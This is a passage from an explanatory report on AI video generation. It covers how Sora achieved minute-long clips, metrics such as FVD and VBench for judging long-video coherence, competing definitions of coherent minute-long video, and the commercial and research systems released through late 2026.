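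OpenAI told reporters only that it had trained Sora on licensed and publicly available video. Salakhutdinov thought the company had probably also used footage from video-game software, because the pictures and some of the camera angles looked unusually smooth. The journalist Brian Merchant found that a Sora clip of a blue bird closely resembled a real video that was probably in the training set, according to Scientific American. If other clips were near copies, they would exaggerate Sora's ability to invent a scene. Unlike OpenAI, the developers of Open-Sora 1.2, a much smaller open model, published its size and the data and computing used to train it. The model has 1.1 billion parameters, was trained on about 80,000 hours of data using 35,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and produces clips of up to 16 seconds.

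So Park and Salakhutdinov were making an informed inference, and OpenAI's account supports it. The technical report attributes Sora's ability to keep objects and three-dimensional scenes consistent "purely" to scale. OpenAI's September 2025 launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, called the original Sora "the GPT-1 moment for video", when simple abilities such as keeping track of hidden objects emerged from more training compute. Such comparisons are loose, since Moore had compared AI video to the later GPT-2 two weeks before Sora's preview.

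In context, OpenAI's phrase "purely phenomena of scale" means only that its engineers did not build in any special rules about objects or three-dimensional space. The general design could still have mattered, and there is some evidence that it did. Gupta and colleagues tested how well models continue real videos, using a score for which lower is better. W.A.L.T scored 3.3 with 313 million parameters, while Google's earlier Video Diffusion model, which used a U-Net, scored 16.2 with 1.1 billion.

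Others at OpenAI have also credited the design. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles and two colleagues explained how patches across space and time make it possible to keep track of hidden objects. The textbook-style survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of designs whose main advantage is how well they scale.

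The most likely explanation combines the two. The transformer design kept improving with more compute, which OpenAI then supplied. To measure how much each contributed, someone would have to train an older design, such as Imagen Video's, with Sora's data and budget. OpenAI hasn't published such a test, and outsiders can't run one without knowing the budget. "Scale, not novelty" fairly describes what OpenAI added in February 2024, but it understates the contribution of research from the previous two years.

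### What became of the case against long video

Longer videos still took much more computation. With the patch size assumed earlier, a five-second clip has 108,000 patches and a minute has 12 times as many, so full attention takes 144 times as many comparisons. Compressing the video fourfold in time cuts the comparisons by a factor of 16 for both clips, which makes a minute much more practical, but it still takes 144 times as many comparisons as five seconds. OpenAI evidently did the remaining computation, whether with full attention or a version that needs less of it. Researchers were still looking for ways to avoid that computation a year later. *MALT Diffusion* (2025) adds a memory to W.A.L.T so that the model can generate video of any length without processing the whole video at once.

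The shortage of captioned video was the obstacle OpenAI came closest to removing. Once a model could write good captions, the company could caption any video it was able to use. It still had to find long footage, and training on that took more compute than training on two-second extracts. But the shortage of captioned video was no longer a reason to expect slow progress, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources.

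If Sora made a minute of video in one pass, it could avoid the build-up of errors that occurs in a chain of clips, but the problem returned for longer videos. OpenAI showed that Sora could extend a clip forwards or backwards in time, including three videos with different beginnings that all lead to the same ending. It didn't publish how many times a video could be extended before it became incoherent. OpenAI also admitted that long samples could be incoherent, so a single pass isn't free of errors either.

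A model can lose track of identity because its window is too short, as Phenaki's was, or because it hasn't learned to keep track of everything in the window. If Sora processed the whole minute together, a short window can't explain its errors with the necklace and the jacket, since the earlier shots were available to it. More compute seems to have helped with both problems, up to a minute. In a video longer than the window, the face behind the tree could still be lost the same way it was in 2022.

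## Deciding what counts as coherent minute-long video

Sora's Tokyo walk counts as coherent minute-long video under a middle definition but not a strict one. Phenaki's story of 2 minutes 28 seconds counts only under a lenient definition, as does a minute of video that a user makes by joining twelve five-second clips. These verdicts depend on how the video reached its length, whether it may contain cuts, which kinds of consistency matter, how sharp and realistic it must be, whether one good sample is enough, and whether the public must have access. Automatic tests can help assess consistency, but a nearly motionless video scores very well on most of them.

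### What a judge has to decide

A minute-long video can come from a single generation or from repeatedly extending a shorter clip. A person who extends a clip step by step can throw away every bad continuation, so only requiring a single generation tests the model alone. But viewers see only the finished video, which is a reason to accept extension.

Newer systems make it harder to say what counts as one generation. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes autoregressive generation as the standard approach to longer video. An autoregressive model extends its own video many times in response to a single request. It seems fairest to count requests and human choices instead of passes through the network. A video made from one prompt and one request then counts as one generation, provided nobody picks among the results along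 the way.

It is harder to decide whether a video with cuts should count. Waseem and Shahzad's survey *Video Is Worth a Thousand Images* (2025) distinguishes single-scene videos, such as a girl dancing against a fixed background, from multi-scene videos, in which new people and objects appear. In a continuous shot, viewers can compare each moment with the one before, so a changed face or building is easy to notice. A cut can hide gradual changes, but films are full of cuts, and a cut also requires the model to show the same person from a new angle.

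A rule against cuts would exclude Sora's best-known clip, which cuts to a close-up halfway through. In *LongTake*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a prompt very similar to that clip's, about a stylish woman strolling down a Tokyo street, as their example of a long take. They expect her walk to continue coherently throughout the shot, a standard OpenAI's clip would not meet.

Coherence can mean that a person keeps the same face, a street keeps the same buildings, fine detail doesn't flicker, movement is smooth, or objects obey physics. Longer videos mainly make it harder to preserve faces and places, so a judge deciding when coherent minute-long video first appeared should give those the most weight and treat physics as part of realism. Sustained motion matters too, because a model can keep a face the same by hardly moving it.

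Low resolution makes identity easier to preserve. A person who takes up 80 of the 128 rows in a Phenaki frame has a head about 10 pixels high, too small for a viewer to tell whether the face has changed. In a frame 720 pixels high, the same head would be 56 pixels high. Enlarging the video afterwards doesn't solve this, because the enlarging model has to invent the detail. A judge interested only in length could still accept small frames, as Metaculus did when it set a minimum of 256 × 256 pixels.

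One good sample shows that a system can produce a coherent minute-long video. Typical samples matter more to a user who pays for every attempt, but outsiders can judge what is typical only if they have access to the system. If the criterion requires public access, however, the date it is met depends on when the company chooses to release the system as well as on when the technology works. Google, for example, withheld Imagen Video even though it worked.

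### Comparing generated clips with real footage

Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, measures how far a set of generated videos differs from a set of real ones. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced it. The calculation has three steps:

1. A network that has learned to recognise human actions in YouTube videos converts each video into a list of numbers.
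2. For each set, the researcher calculates the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how they vary.
3. The researcher then compares the real set (R) with the generated set (G):

FVD = |μ_R − μ_G|² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If the network produced only one number per video, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the real videos have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance is then 3² + 1² = 10. A lower distance is better, and it rises both when the generated clips are wrong on average and when they are too alike.

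FVD compares sets of videos, so it cannot score a single one such as the Tokyo walk. It matched human opinion fairly well on the short clips of its time, which had only 16 frames. When an older frame-by-frame measure called SSIM could not separate a group of models, FVD agreed with human raters in 74.9% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with each other in 77.8%. Unterthiner and colleagues found that FVD's agreement with raters was close to chance when two models were less than 50 points apart.

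FVD is much less reliable for long video. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that it is "essentially blind" to unrealistic repetition over time. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) distorted real videos to test FVD's sensitivity to inconsistency over time. They warped or blurred every frame of a video the same way in one set, and each frame differently in the other. The individual frames were about equally bad in both sets. The added inconsistency raised FVD by 35.7% for time-lapse skies but by only 3.6% for videos of faces.

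Ge and colleagues also compared two versions of a model on 128-frame videos. The version with natural motion scored 190.82, and the one whose motion had collapsed into repeated patterns scored 172.71, although lower scores are supposed to be better. When they replaced the action-recognition network with one that had first learned from unlabelled video, the natural version scored 332.80 and the collapsed one 616.74, a ranking that matched what people could see.

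### VBench and the problem of still video

VBench avoids a single overall number. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, divided video quality into 16 measures and wrote about 100 prompts for each. Four of the measures are especially relevant to coherence, and their formulas determine what a completely still video would score:

| Measure | How VBench computes it | Score of a still video |
|---|---|---|
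| Subject consistency | Similarity of each frame to the first frame and to the previous one, according to the image network DINO | 100% |
| Background consistency | The same calculation with another image network, CLIP | 100% |
| Flicker | Average difference in pixel values between neighbouring frames, measured on static scenes and converted so that higher is better | 100% |
| Amount of motion ("dynamic degree") | Share of a model's videos that count as moving, judged by the strongest 5% of movement between frames | 0% |

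For a video of *T* frames, subject consistency is

S = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ½(d₁·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t), summed from t = 2 to T

where *d_t* is DINO's description of frame *t*, scaled to length 1, so that two identical frames have a product of 1. Suppose the man in the red coat goes behind the tree halfway through a clip and a different man comes out. Each frame has a similarity of 0.99 to the one before, and the similarity to the first frame falls from 0.97 to 0.75 at the tree. The frames before the tree average 0.98 and those after it 0.87, so the clip scores 92.5%. These similarities are invented, but they show how little the measure might punish a serious failure. A clip in which the man never moved would score 100%.

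The models of 2023 showed the same trade-off. Among the four that Huang and colleagues tested, CogVideo had the highest subject consistency, at 92.2%, and the least motion, at 42.2%. VideoCrafter had the lowest consistency, at 86.2%, and the most motion, at 89.7%. LaVie and ModelScope fell between them on both measures, and the consistency ranking was the reverse of the motion ranking. The researchers warn that a model can "cheat" by generating nearly static scenes, and *VBench++* (2024), an extended version of the benchmark, repeats the warning. Some of the trade-off is legitimate, since a running dog is harder to keep consistent than a sleeping one. For both reasons, a consistency score means little without the motion score.

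Averaging scores for motion and consistency can hide a weakness in one of them. In tests reported in *Steady-Forcing* (2026), the model Causal-Forcing had a higher VBench average than the paper's own method because it produced more motion, although its backgrounds were less consistent. Which model is better depends on whether the user wants more motion or a more stable scene.

Human comparison is slower than automatic scoring but less easily fooled. For VBench, annotators watched two videos made from the same prompt and chose the better one on a single quality, such as flicker. A win earned a model one point and a tie half a point. Four models make six pairs, so 100 prompts with five sets of videos each require 3,000 comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that the resulting rankings correlated highly with the automatic ones. A comparison only shows which video is better, and both could be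 poor. To decide whether a milestone has been reached, viewers also need a threshold, such as whether they would accept the video as realistic.

### Measuring decline over a minute or more

A long video can start well and get steadily worse, and an average score over the whole video does not show when the decline happens. Scoring short clips separately can miss gradual changes, because a face that changes slowly can look constant within every clip and still be a different face after a minute. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) evaluates 60-second videos mostly in two-second clips, and therefore warns that scores from within clips do not establish that the subject still matches the opening. Its whole-video scores for subject and background also compare the clips with each other.

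Several recent tests measure decline directly, but they use different calculations. *StreamAV-Bench* (2026) takes the difference in quality between the first and last 30 seconds. *HiAR* (2026) divides a 20-second video into five segments and fits a straight line to their scores, and *AAD-1* (2026) uses the standard deviation of image quality over time. *Inferix* (2025) measures relative change, separately for sharpness, motion, visual appeal, background and subject. Two invented videos with five quality scores each show why the choice matters:

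| Quality in each segment | First–last difference | Slope per segment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 65, 60, 55, 50 | 20 | −5 | 7.1 |
| 70, 60, 50, 60, 70 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

The first–last difference and the slope miss the collapse in the middle of the second video. The standard deviation detects it, but barely distinguishes it from the first video's steady decline.

Shin and colleagues published some of the most recent results in October 2026. They tested ID-Forcing, their own method for making existing models run longer, with 128 prompts at 480 × 832 pixels. To measure colour stability, they compare the distribution of hues in the first and last frames, and a score of 100 means that the two are identical. To measure motion stability, they compare the amount of motion in the first and last five seconds. The base model Self-Forcing generates video in chunks and trained on five-second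 videos, while LongLive trained on videos up to a minute long. The ID-Forcing rows show the method applied to Self-Forcing, and higher is better in every column:

| Length | System | Subject consistency | Amount of motion | Colour stability | Motion stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | Self-Forcing | 96.3 | 36.8 | 30.6 | 53.1 |
| 60 s | LongLive | 97.6 | 44.1 | 59.7 | 93.8 |
| 60 s | ID-Forcing | 96.8 | 65.8 | 71.9 | 93.0 |
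| 240 s | Self-Forcing | 95.6 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 56.3 |
| 240 s | LongLive | 97.6 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 85.2 |
| 240 s | ID-Forcing | 96.7 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 92.2 |

Subject consistency varies by only two points across the table, even though Self-Forcing's videos lose their colours and tend to freeze. Shin and colleagues explain that a degenerated video's neighbouring frames become nearly identical, which raises its score on some consistency measures. But in a study with 20 participants and 20 prompts, viewers preferred ID-Forcing to Self-Forcing in 96% of comparisons on subject consistency and in every comparison of the videos overall. The study is small, and its organisers were testing their own method, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be due to chance.

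The stability scores have weaknesses too. A video that is still at both ends gets full marks for motion stability. A video that moves from a beach to a forest loses points for colour even though nothing has gone wrong. The Tokyo walk might also lose points for colour, because it cuts from a street scene to a close-up.

Other results from 2026 confirm that both picture quality and motion are hard to sustain. In *Quant VideoGen* (2026), Self-Forcing's image quality score fell from 74.33 in a 350-frame video to 65.87 in a 1,400-frame one, which lasts about 90 seconds. Park and colleagues trained on real long videos and scored above 90 for motion at both 30 and 60 seconds, while the rival methods with more attractive pictures scored 58 or less. Even a high motion score can be misleading, because some of the motion it counts may be in scenery that should stay still. *SNF-Bench* (Minar, Oh and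 Park, 2026) tested scenes filmed by a fixed camera and separated the parts that should move from those that should not. Ranking the videos by motion in the whole frame gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by how well the still parts stayed in place.

These scores come from open research models, and the ones in the table have only 1.3 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to what the largest commercial systems can do.

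### One good clip out of how many attempts

On its own, the Tokyo walk proves only that Sora's success rate was above zero. If each attempt at a clip has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% success rate, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one good clip, even though a user who tries once will fail 19 times out of 20.

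Ge and colleagues measured how much selecting clips can improve a model's FVD score, where lower is better. They generated 16,384 clips from each of several models and chose 2,048 in a way designed to lower FVD, which cut the score by 40% to 70%. They then froze every clip by repeating its first frame 16 times. Before selection, one model's moving clips of time-lapse skies scored 157.13 and its frozen clips scored 230.64. Selection lowered the frozen clips' score to 115.55, which is better than the unselected moving clips' score.

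The remedy is to fix the prompts in advance and count only the first attempt at each. Using more prompts also makes the measured success rate more precise. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 percentage points with 20 prompts and 5 with 100.

### Three definitions applied to three videos

The following definitions combine these choices into three standards:

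- Lenient: an AI system has generated every frame of a video lasting a minute or more from any number of written prompts, at any resolution and with any amount of joining or extension, and most viewers can follow what happens from beginning to end.
- Middle: someone has shown at least one video of a minute or more that an AI system made from a single written prompt, without a person joining or editing clips, at 256 × 256 pixels or more, and most viewers who watch it once at normal speed find it realistic, with the same main subject and setting throughout and motion that continues to the end.
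- Strict: the public can use an AI system that, on its first attempt at each of 100 varied prompts fixed in advance, succeeds at least half the time in turning one request into a continuous, realistic shot of a minute or more, at 1280 × 720 pixels or more, with motion to the end and no change in people, objects or scenery that most viewers can find by pausing and replaying.

The middle definition allows a system to extend its own video, because OpenAI never fully confirmed that it made the Tokyo walk in one pass. It also allows a developer's best sample, so it tests whether a system can make such a video at all, while the strict definition tests whether users can rely on it to do so.

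| Video | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenaki's story | Pass | Fail: 19 prompts and unrealistic pictures | Fail |
| Sora's Tokyo walk | Pass | Pass | Fail: a selected clip from a preview, with a cut and changes to the woman's clothes |
| Twelve joined five-second clips | Pass, if viewers can follow the events | Fail: a person joined them | Fail |

Phenaki's story fails the middle definition because it used 19 prompts. It would fail on realism even if the definition allowed that many, because Phenaki's developers wrote that its output could not yet pass for real video. Resolution is not an obstacle, since the developers enlarged the video with a separate model.

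Sora's pass in the table is less secure than it looks. It is based on written reactions to the clip, including one that called the close-up consistent and detailed, and a proper test with viewers might give a different result. It also depends on watching once at normal speed, because viewers who paused could notice the missing necklace and the longer jacket. A ban on cuts would exclude the clip however good it looked.

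The twelve joined clips fail the middle definition because a person joined them. Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues, in *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation*, describe systems that split a story into smaller prompts, generate a picture for each, animate between the pictures and stitch the results together. The same minute of video could pass if such a system produced it from one prompt and the character looked the same in every part. That consistency was still difficult to achieve in 2025. Elmoghany and colleagues found that characters and scenes were hard to keep consistent in videos longer than 16 seconds, and that methods reaching 150 seconds often produced repetitive frames.

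The definitions can be adapted to the Metaculus question by changing "a minute" to "two minutes". Phenaki's story still meets the lenient definition, but the Tokyo walk and the joined clips are too short to meet any of the three.

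## What was released after Sora: Veo, Kling, open models and their successors

In November 2026, leading commercial services made clips of up to about 30 seconds in a single generation, half as long as the longest in OpenAI's preview of Sora. Google and the Chinese company Kuaishou had both announced models in mid-2024 that could make a minute or more of video, but most people's first clips from those model families lasted between five and eight seconds. Users who wanted longer videos extended clips or joined them, and later had an AI agent do the joining. Meanwhile, researchers found ways to make smaller models generate videos lasting minutes.

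### Announced lengths and the lengths people got

The table gives the developers' own figures for the main releases up to the end of 2025. "Open" means anyone can download the trained model, and a dash means there was no separate figure for extension at release.

| Date | System | Longest length announced | Single generation at release | Length by extension or joining | Resolution | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
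| May 2024 | Veo (Google) | Over a minute | Not stated | Over a minute | 1080p | Waiting list |
| June 2024 | Kling (Kuaishou) | 2 minutes | 5 s | About 3 minutes | 1080p announced | Waiting list in a Chinese app |
| June 2024 | Gen-3 Alpha (Runway) | 10 s | 5 or 10 s | 40 s, added later | 1280 × 768 | Paying subscribers |
| Aug 2024 | CogVideoX (Zhipu AI) | 6 s | 6 s | – | 720 × 480 | Open |
| Dec 2024 | HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 5 s | 5 s | – | 1280 × 720 | Open |
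| Dec 2024 | Sora, public release (OpenAI) | 20 s | 5 or 20 s, depending on the plan | – | 720p or 1080p | ChatGPT subscribers in some countries |
| Dec 2024 | Veo 2 (Google) | "Minutes" | 8 s | – | 4K announced, 720p at release | Waiting list |
| Feb 2025 | Wan 2.1 (Alibaba) | 5 s | 5 s | – | 720p | Open |
| Apr 2025 | Nova Reel 1.1 (Amazon) | 2 minutes | 6 s | 2 minutes | 1280 × 720 | Amazon's cloud customers |
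| May 2025 | Veo 3 (Google) | 8 s | 8 s | – | 720p | US subscribers to Google's top plan |
| Sept 2025 | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 10 s | 10 s | – | 720p | Invitation-only app |
| Oct 2025 | Veo 3.1 (Google) | 8 s | 8 s | 148 s | 720p or 1080p | Developers and paying subscribers |

The video length Kuaishou announced for Kling was 24 times what its first users could generate at once. The gap was smaller for OpenAI, which released Sora on 9 December 2024, ten months after the preview, with a limit of 20 seconds on the $200-a-month Pro plan. People on the $20 Plus plan got five seconds at a lower resolution from the same model, so the five-second limit was a commercial decision. The reason for the 20-second limit is less clear, but OpenAI had replaced the previewed model with a faster one called Sora Turbo, and may have given up some length for speed.

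The open models' clips were no longer than those of the private systems of 2022. HunyuanVideo generated 129 frames, one more than Imagen Video had two years earlier, and both clips lasted a little over five seconds. HunyuanVideo's picture was much better, and anyone can download and alter its 13 billion parameters. Most of the recent research on longer video starts from models like HunyuanVideo and Wan, because outsiders can't retrain Sora or Veo.

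Amazon's Nova Reel 1.1 looks most like a two-minute generator, but it builds its longer videos from six-second shots. The newsletter GenAI Works reported in April 2025 that it allowed up to two minutes of video, which takes 20 shots. The customer can write a single prompt and let the system divide the video into shots, though each shot is still six seconds long.

Google used clip extension to make longer videos with Veo 3.1. A developer can extend an eight-second clip 20 times, adding seven seconds each time, for a total of 148 seconds. The model bases each extension on the final second of the video so far. That is a little more context than Phenaki's five frames, but the model can still fail to reproduce a face that is hidden throughout that second. Google recommended the feature mainly for longer establishing shots, where a landscape or a street matters more than a face.

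Within weeks of Sora 2's launch, OpenAI raised the maximum video length to 15 seconds for free users and 25 seconds for Pro users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave Sora 2 two big upgrades*. Pro users also got Storyboard, a tool for merging several scenes.

### How film-makers turned Sora's clips into shorts

OpenAI gave a small group of film-makers access to Sora before its public release, and in March 2024 it published seven of their short films. The best documented is *Air Head*, by the Toronto group shy kids, about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, described the work to the visual-effects site fxguide that April. He guessed that the group had generated about 300 times as much footage as it used, or about five hours of video for each minute of finished film.

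The group had no way to fix a character's appearance from one shot to the next, so it repeated a detailed description in every prompt. Even then, the balloon changed colour or appeared with a face on it, and the editors removed or recoloured the unwanted parts by hand. Many shots looked like slow motion and had to be sped up. The group also generated clips at a low resolution to save time and enlarged them with separate software. Cederberg compared the process to making a documentary, in which the editors look through a lot of footage to find a story.

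The 300-to-1 ratio gives some idea of how far OpenAI's selected clips were from an ordinary user's experience, and it came from people OpenAI had chosen to show the system at its best. But it is one person's rough guess about one film, and some of the discarded clips may have been good footage that didn't fit.

Film-makers using other tools worked in much the same way. MIT Technology Review presented *Somme Requiem*, a two-and-a-half-minute film about soldiers in the Christmas truce of 1914, made by the Los Angeles company Myles. Human editors assembled it from dozens of Runway shots, corrected the colours and added music. Since there were at least two dozen shots, they averaged about six seconds or less. The empty woods and deserted camp looked great, but the soldiers had mangled fingers and distorted faces, and the reviewer thought a longer film would have been dull. Myles's founder, Josh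 Kahn, expected the future of storytelling to be "a hybrid workflow".

Both films show that people could make watchable films without a model that could sustain a scene for minutes, and this influenced what companies built next. Neither film is evidence that a model could sustain a scene for that long.

### Sora's closure and the 30-second clips of 2026

In a notice at the top of its Sora 2 launch announcement, OpenAI says the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, less than seven months after the launch. OpenAI gives no reason there, so the closure isn't evidence that the videos were too expensive or too poor in quality. The closure also means that outsiders can no longer measure how often the Sora app succeeded on a first attempt.

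Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced the launch of Gemini Omni Flash, a model that makes and edits video, to paying subscribers worldwide. Its clips lasted 10 seconds, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Much of the other evidence for 2026 comes from Higgsfield, whose website gives customers access to many developers' models. Higgsfield publishes each model's limits in a running list of updates, *What's new*.

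| System | On sale by | Single generation | Length by extension | Resolution | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | July 2026 | 10 s | – | 720p | Google subscribers |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | Aug 2026 | 30 s | – | 720p; 4K by upscaling | Higgsfield users in most countries |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | Late Aug 2026 | 10 s | 40 s | 720p; 4K by upscaling | Developers, as a preview |
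| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | Late Aug 2026 | 30 s | – | 1080p | Higgsfield users |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (xAI) | Oct 2026 | 15 s | Yes, limit not stated | 1080p | Higgsfield users |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | Oct 2026 | 30 s | – | 1080p | Higgsfield users |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 5 Nov 2026 | 15 s | 30 s on Higgsfield | 720p; 4K by upscaling | Developers, and anyone with a Google account |

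Google was behind its Chinese rivals on this measure. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists a maximum of 10 seconds, and TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* explains that users could reach 40 seconds only by extending a clip at least three times. In Google's example in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, the developer sends the model a reference to the previous clip and the instruction "Continue the scene."

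*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced Google's November version, with native generation of 15-second clips, up from ten, better consistency and a 30% price cut. According to the television trade site Mediasat, developers pay $0.07 per second of 720p video, and users of Google's free video editor, Vids, can make 15-second clips at no extra cost. Google also reported far fewer unwanted jump cuts during continuous camera moves, which suggests that the previous version had trouble keeping even ten seconds unbroken. The company conceded that the model still struggles with fast sports, quick changes in the script and complicated physics.

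A 30-second generation can contain several shots. Higgsfield (2026) advertises its Cinema Studio 4.0 as making "30-second multi-shot scenes", up from 15-second clips in the previous version. Users can set the editing pace anywhere from one continuous shot to a fast, chaotic sequence. They can also supply up to 50 reference images and videos, up from nine, to keep a character or product looking the same. Some of the extra length therefore replaces work an editor would have done, and a published limit of 30 seconds doesn't measure how long a face or a street stays consistent without a cut.

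### What Higgsfield's ten-minute videos consist of

In mid-October 2026, several outlets reported a much bigger jump in video length. *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (gen-ai.news, 2026) credited the jump to "longer native generation" and called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the "backbone" of the extended video. If that were right, Higgsfield's single-generation length would be 20 times that of Kling 4.0.

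Higgsfield's own descriptions don't support it. No video model on its list generates more than 30 seconds at a time. The tool that matches the reported length is Explainer, which makes narrated videos of up to ten minutes by running one voiceover over a series of 10-second blocks, so a ten-minute video has about 60 of them. The blocks share a visual style such as ink sketch or painted texture, and Explainer offers no photorealistic option. Higgsfield's other long formats also seem to be assembled from separate parts. Content Factory, for instance, makes videos of up to five minutes and produces a script, characters, scenes with voiceover and an edit.

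Higgsfield doesn't use GPT-6 Astra to draw the frames either. In Higgsfield's guide to a related product, Astra handles coding, logic and "multi-step orchestration", while Higgsfield supplies the creative assets. *AI 长视频时代来临*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, follows OpenAI's announcement more closely and describes the same arrangement. Astra lets an agent call outside tools for jobs such as 3D modelling, and Higgsfield uses this to keep characters, scenes and details consistent throughout a long video. The company has made tutorials of more than ten minutes this way for a YouTube channel with almost 500,000 subscribers.

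The timing is also odd, because Explainer was probably available two months before OpenAI released Astra. It sits lower on Higgsfield's list than an app contest that opened on 8 July. Higgsfield may have meant a newer workflow in October, or an improvement in quality. Either way, the reported rise from one minute to ten was in how much video the software would plan and assemble per request.

This is still useful to customers, who previously had to do the assembly themselves. Explainer's animated output would fail the middle definition's realism condition, but photorealistic output from the same process could pass.

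### Models that learn to recover from their own errors

Researchers have pursued two approaches to videos of several minutes. One is to improve the autoregressive model itself, so that it can keep extending a video without the picture falling apart. Phenaki's difficulty was that it trained on clean footage and then had to continue from its own flawed frames. *Self-Forcing++*, a paper from October 2025, deals with this by making the flawed frames part of the training. It uses a large "teacher" model, which can make only five seconds of video, to train a smaller "student":

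1. The student generates a long video, up to 100 seconds in the main experiments. Errors accumulate, as they would in use.
2. The researchers take a short window from somewhere in that video and add noise to it.
3. The teacher, which has seen a great deal of ordinary video, indicates how the noisy window should look once clean.
4. Training moves the student's output closer to the teacher's version, and the process repeats with other windows.

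The student is thus trained to recover a good picture from a bad one. The teacher processes at most five seconds at a time, so training requires neither a dataset of captioned long videos nor a computer large enough to process a whole one. During generation, the student stores its calculations for recent frames and discards the oldest, so each new second takes the same amount of computation. With more training compute, the researchers reached 4 minutes 15 seconds, close to the limit set by how many frames the underlying model could number.

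A teacher model that processes five seconds at a time can detect smeared hands or washed-out colours, but it can't detect that a woman's nose has changed between 10 seconds and 90 seconds. This kind of training should therefore improve picture quality more than consistency of identity. The ID-Forcing results, though limited, fit this expectation, because the largest gains were in colour and motion.

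FramePack, which Lvmin Zhang and Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford published in April 2025, is aimed at the memory problem. A rolling store forgets old frames completely. FramePack keeps all of them and compresses the older ones more. In its simplest form, if the newest frame takes up *L* units of the model's attention, the one before it takes *L*/2, the one before that *L*/4, and so on. The total is

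*L* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) < 2*L*

so the model's input never exceeds twice the size of a single frame, whether the video has 50 frames behind it or 5,000. The price is detail. After ten halvings a frame has about a thousandth of its original share, which is too little to preserve a face, and Zhang and Agrawala also tested gentler schedules and ones that keep the opening frame sharp. To reduce drift, their method can generate the end of a section first and then fill in the middle, so that the video has a fixed point to head towards. They reported making a minute of video at 30 frames a second, or 1,800 frames, on a laptop with 6 gigabytes of graphics memory.

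Generation has also become faster. LongLive, one of the models in the ID-Forcing comparison, generates about 20 frames a second on a single high-end Nvidia chip, slightly faster than the 16 frames a second at which its videos play. In July 2025 the Israeli company Lightricks released a version of its open LTX-Video model that streams up to 60 seconds of video while the user watches.

By late 2025, anyone with a good graphics card could generate a minute of continuous AI video. The models that run on such cards are small, however, and their pictures are plainly worse than those of Kling or Veo. Most of the tests also use prompts about a single activity in a single place, such as a person walking along a beach, so few things have to leave the frame and return.

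### Agents that plan, generate and check

The other approach leaves the video model unchanged and uses AI agents to manage production. One agent turns the request into a script and a shot list, and others create reference pictures, call the video model for each shot and inspect the result. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed VBench, argue in *ViMax* that long video needs story planning and visual consistency, and that methods for short clips provide neither. Their examples consist of several shots.

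Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, a post by Yale Song and Yiwen Song from 24 September 2026, presents a multi-agent system that makes long narratives without supervision. They developed it to deal with "identity drift and cascading failures" in existing pipelines, which run straight from script to finished video. In these pipelines, an early mistake affects every later step. If the first picture of the heroine gives her a scar that isn't in the script, every later shot will copy the scar.

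*A2RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026), one of the papers behind the post, combines the two approaches. It also extends a video piece by piece, but it separates creating new material from keeping that material consistent with what came before. The paper describes the process as a closed loop, which generally means that the system checks what it has just produced and corrects it before going on, whereas an ordinary autoregressive model continues from its last frames without correcting them.

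A rough calculation shows why checking helps so much. If a ten-minute video is made of 60 ten-second clips, and each has a 95% chance of being free of visible faults, the chance that all 60 are good without any checking is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the faulty clips and never rejects a good one. Out of 1,000 generated clips, it would accept 950 good ones and 5 bad ones on average, so about 0.5% of accepted clips would be faulty. The chance of a clean ten minutes would rise to about 73%, and the system would need only 63 generations on average instead of 60.

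The rates are invented, and the 90% is the most doubtful. A model that can analyse images can spot a sixth finger fairly easily. To notice that a kitchen window is on the wrong wall, the agent has to compare the new clip with one from six minutes earlier, and it has to know which earlier clip to look at. If the agent catches only half of the faults, the chance of a clean video falls to about 21%. Rejecting good clips also wastes money, though it doesn't harm the result.

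Agents can regenerate one bad clip and keep the other 59, which is an advantage over generating one long video. However, something can change at every clip boundary. Cuts hide many of these changes, so the method suits narrated explainers and advertisements better than a continuous shot of a walk through a city.

Neither approach had clearly won by November 2026. In their 2025 survey, Elmoghany and colleagues wrote that the best models usually produced 5 to 16 seconds of video, and noted that people often call even these clips "long-form videos". A year later, the longest clips from commercial models were about twice as long. Videos that ran for minutes were either continuous but of modest quality, or good-looking but assembled from pieces.

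### Why commercial clips stayed short

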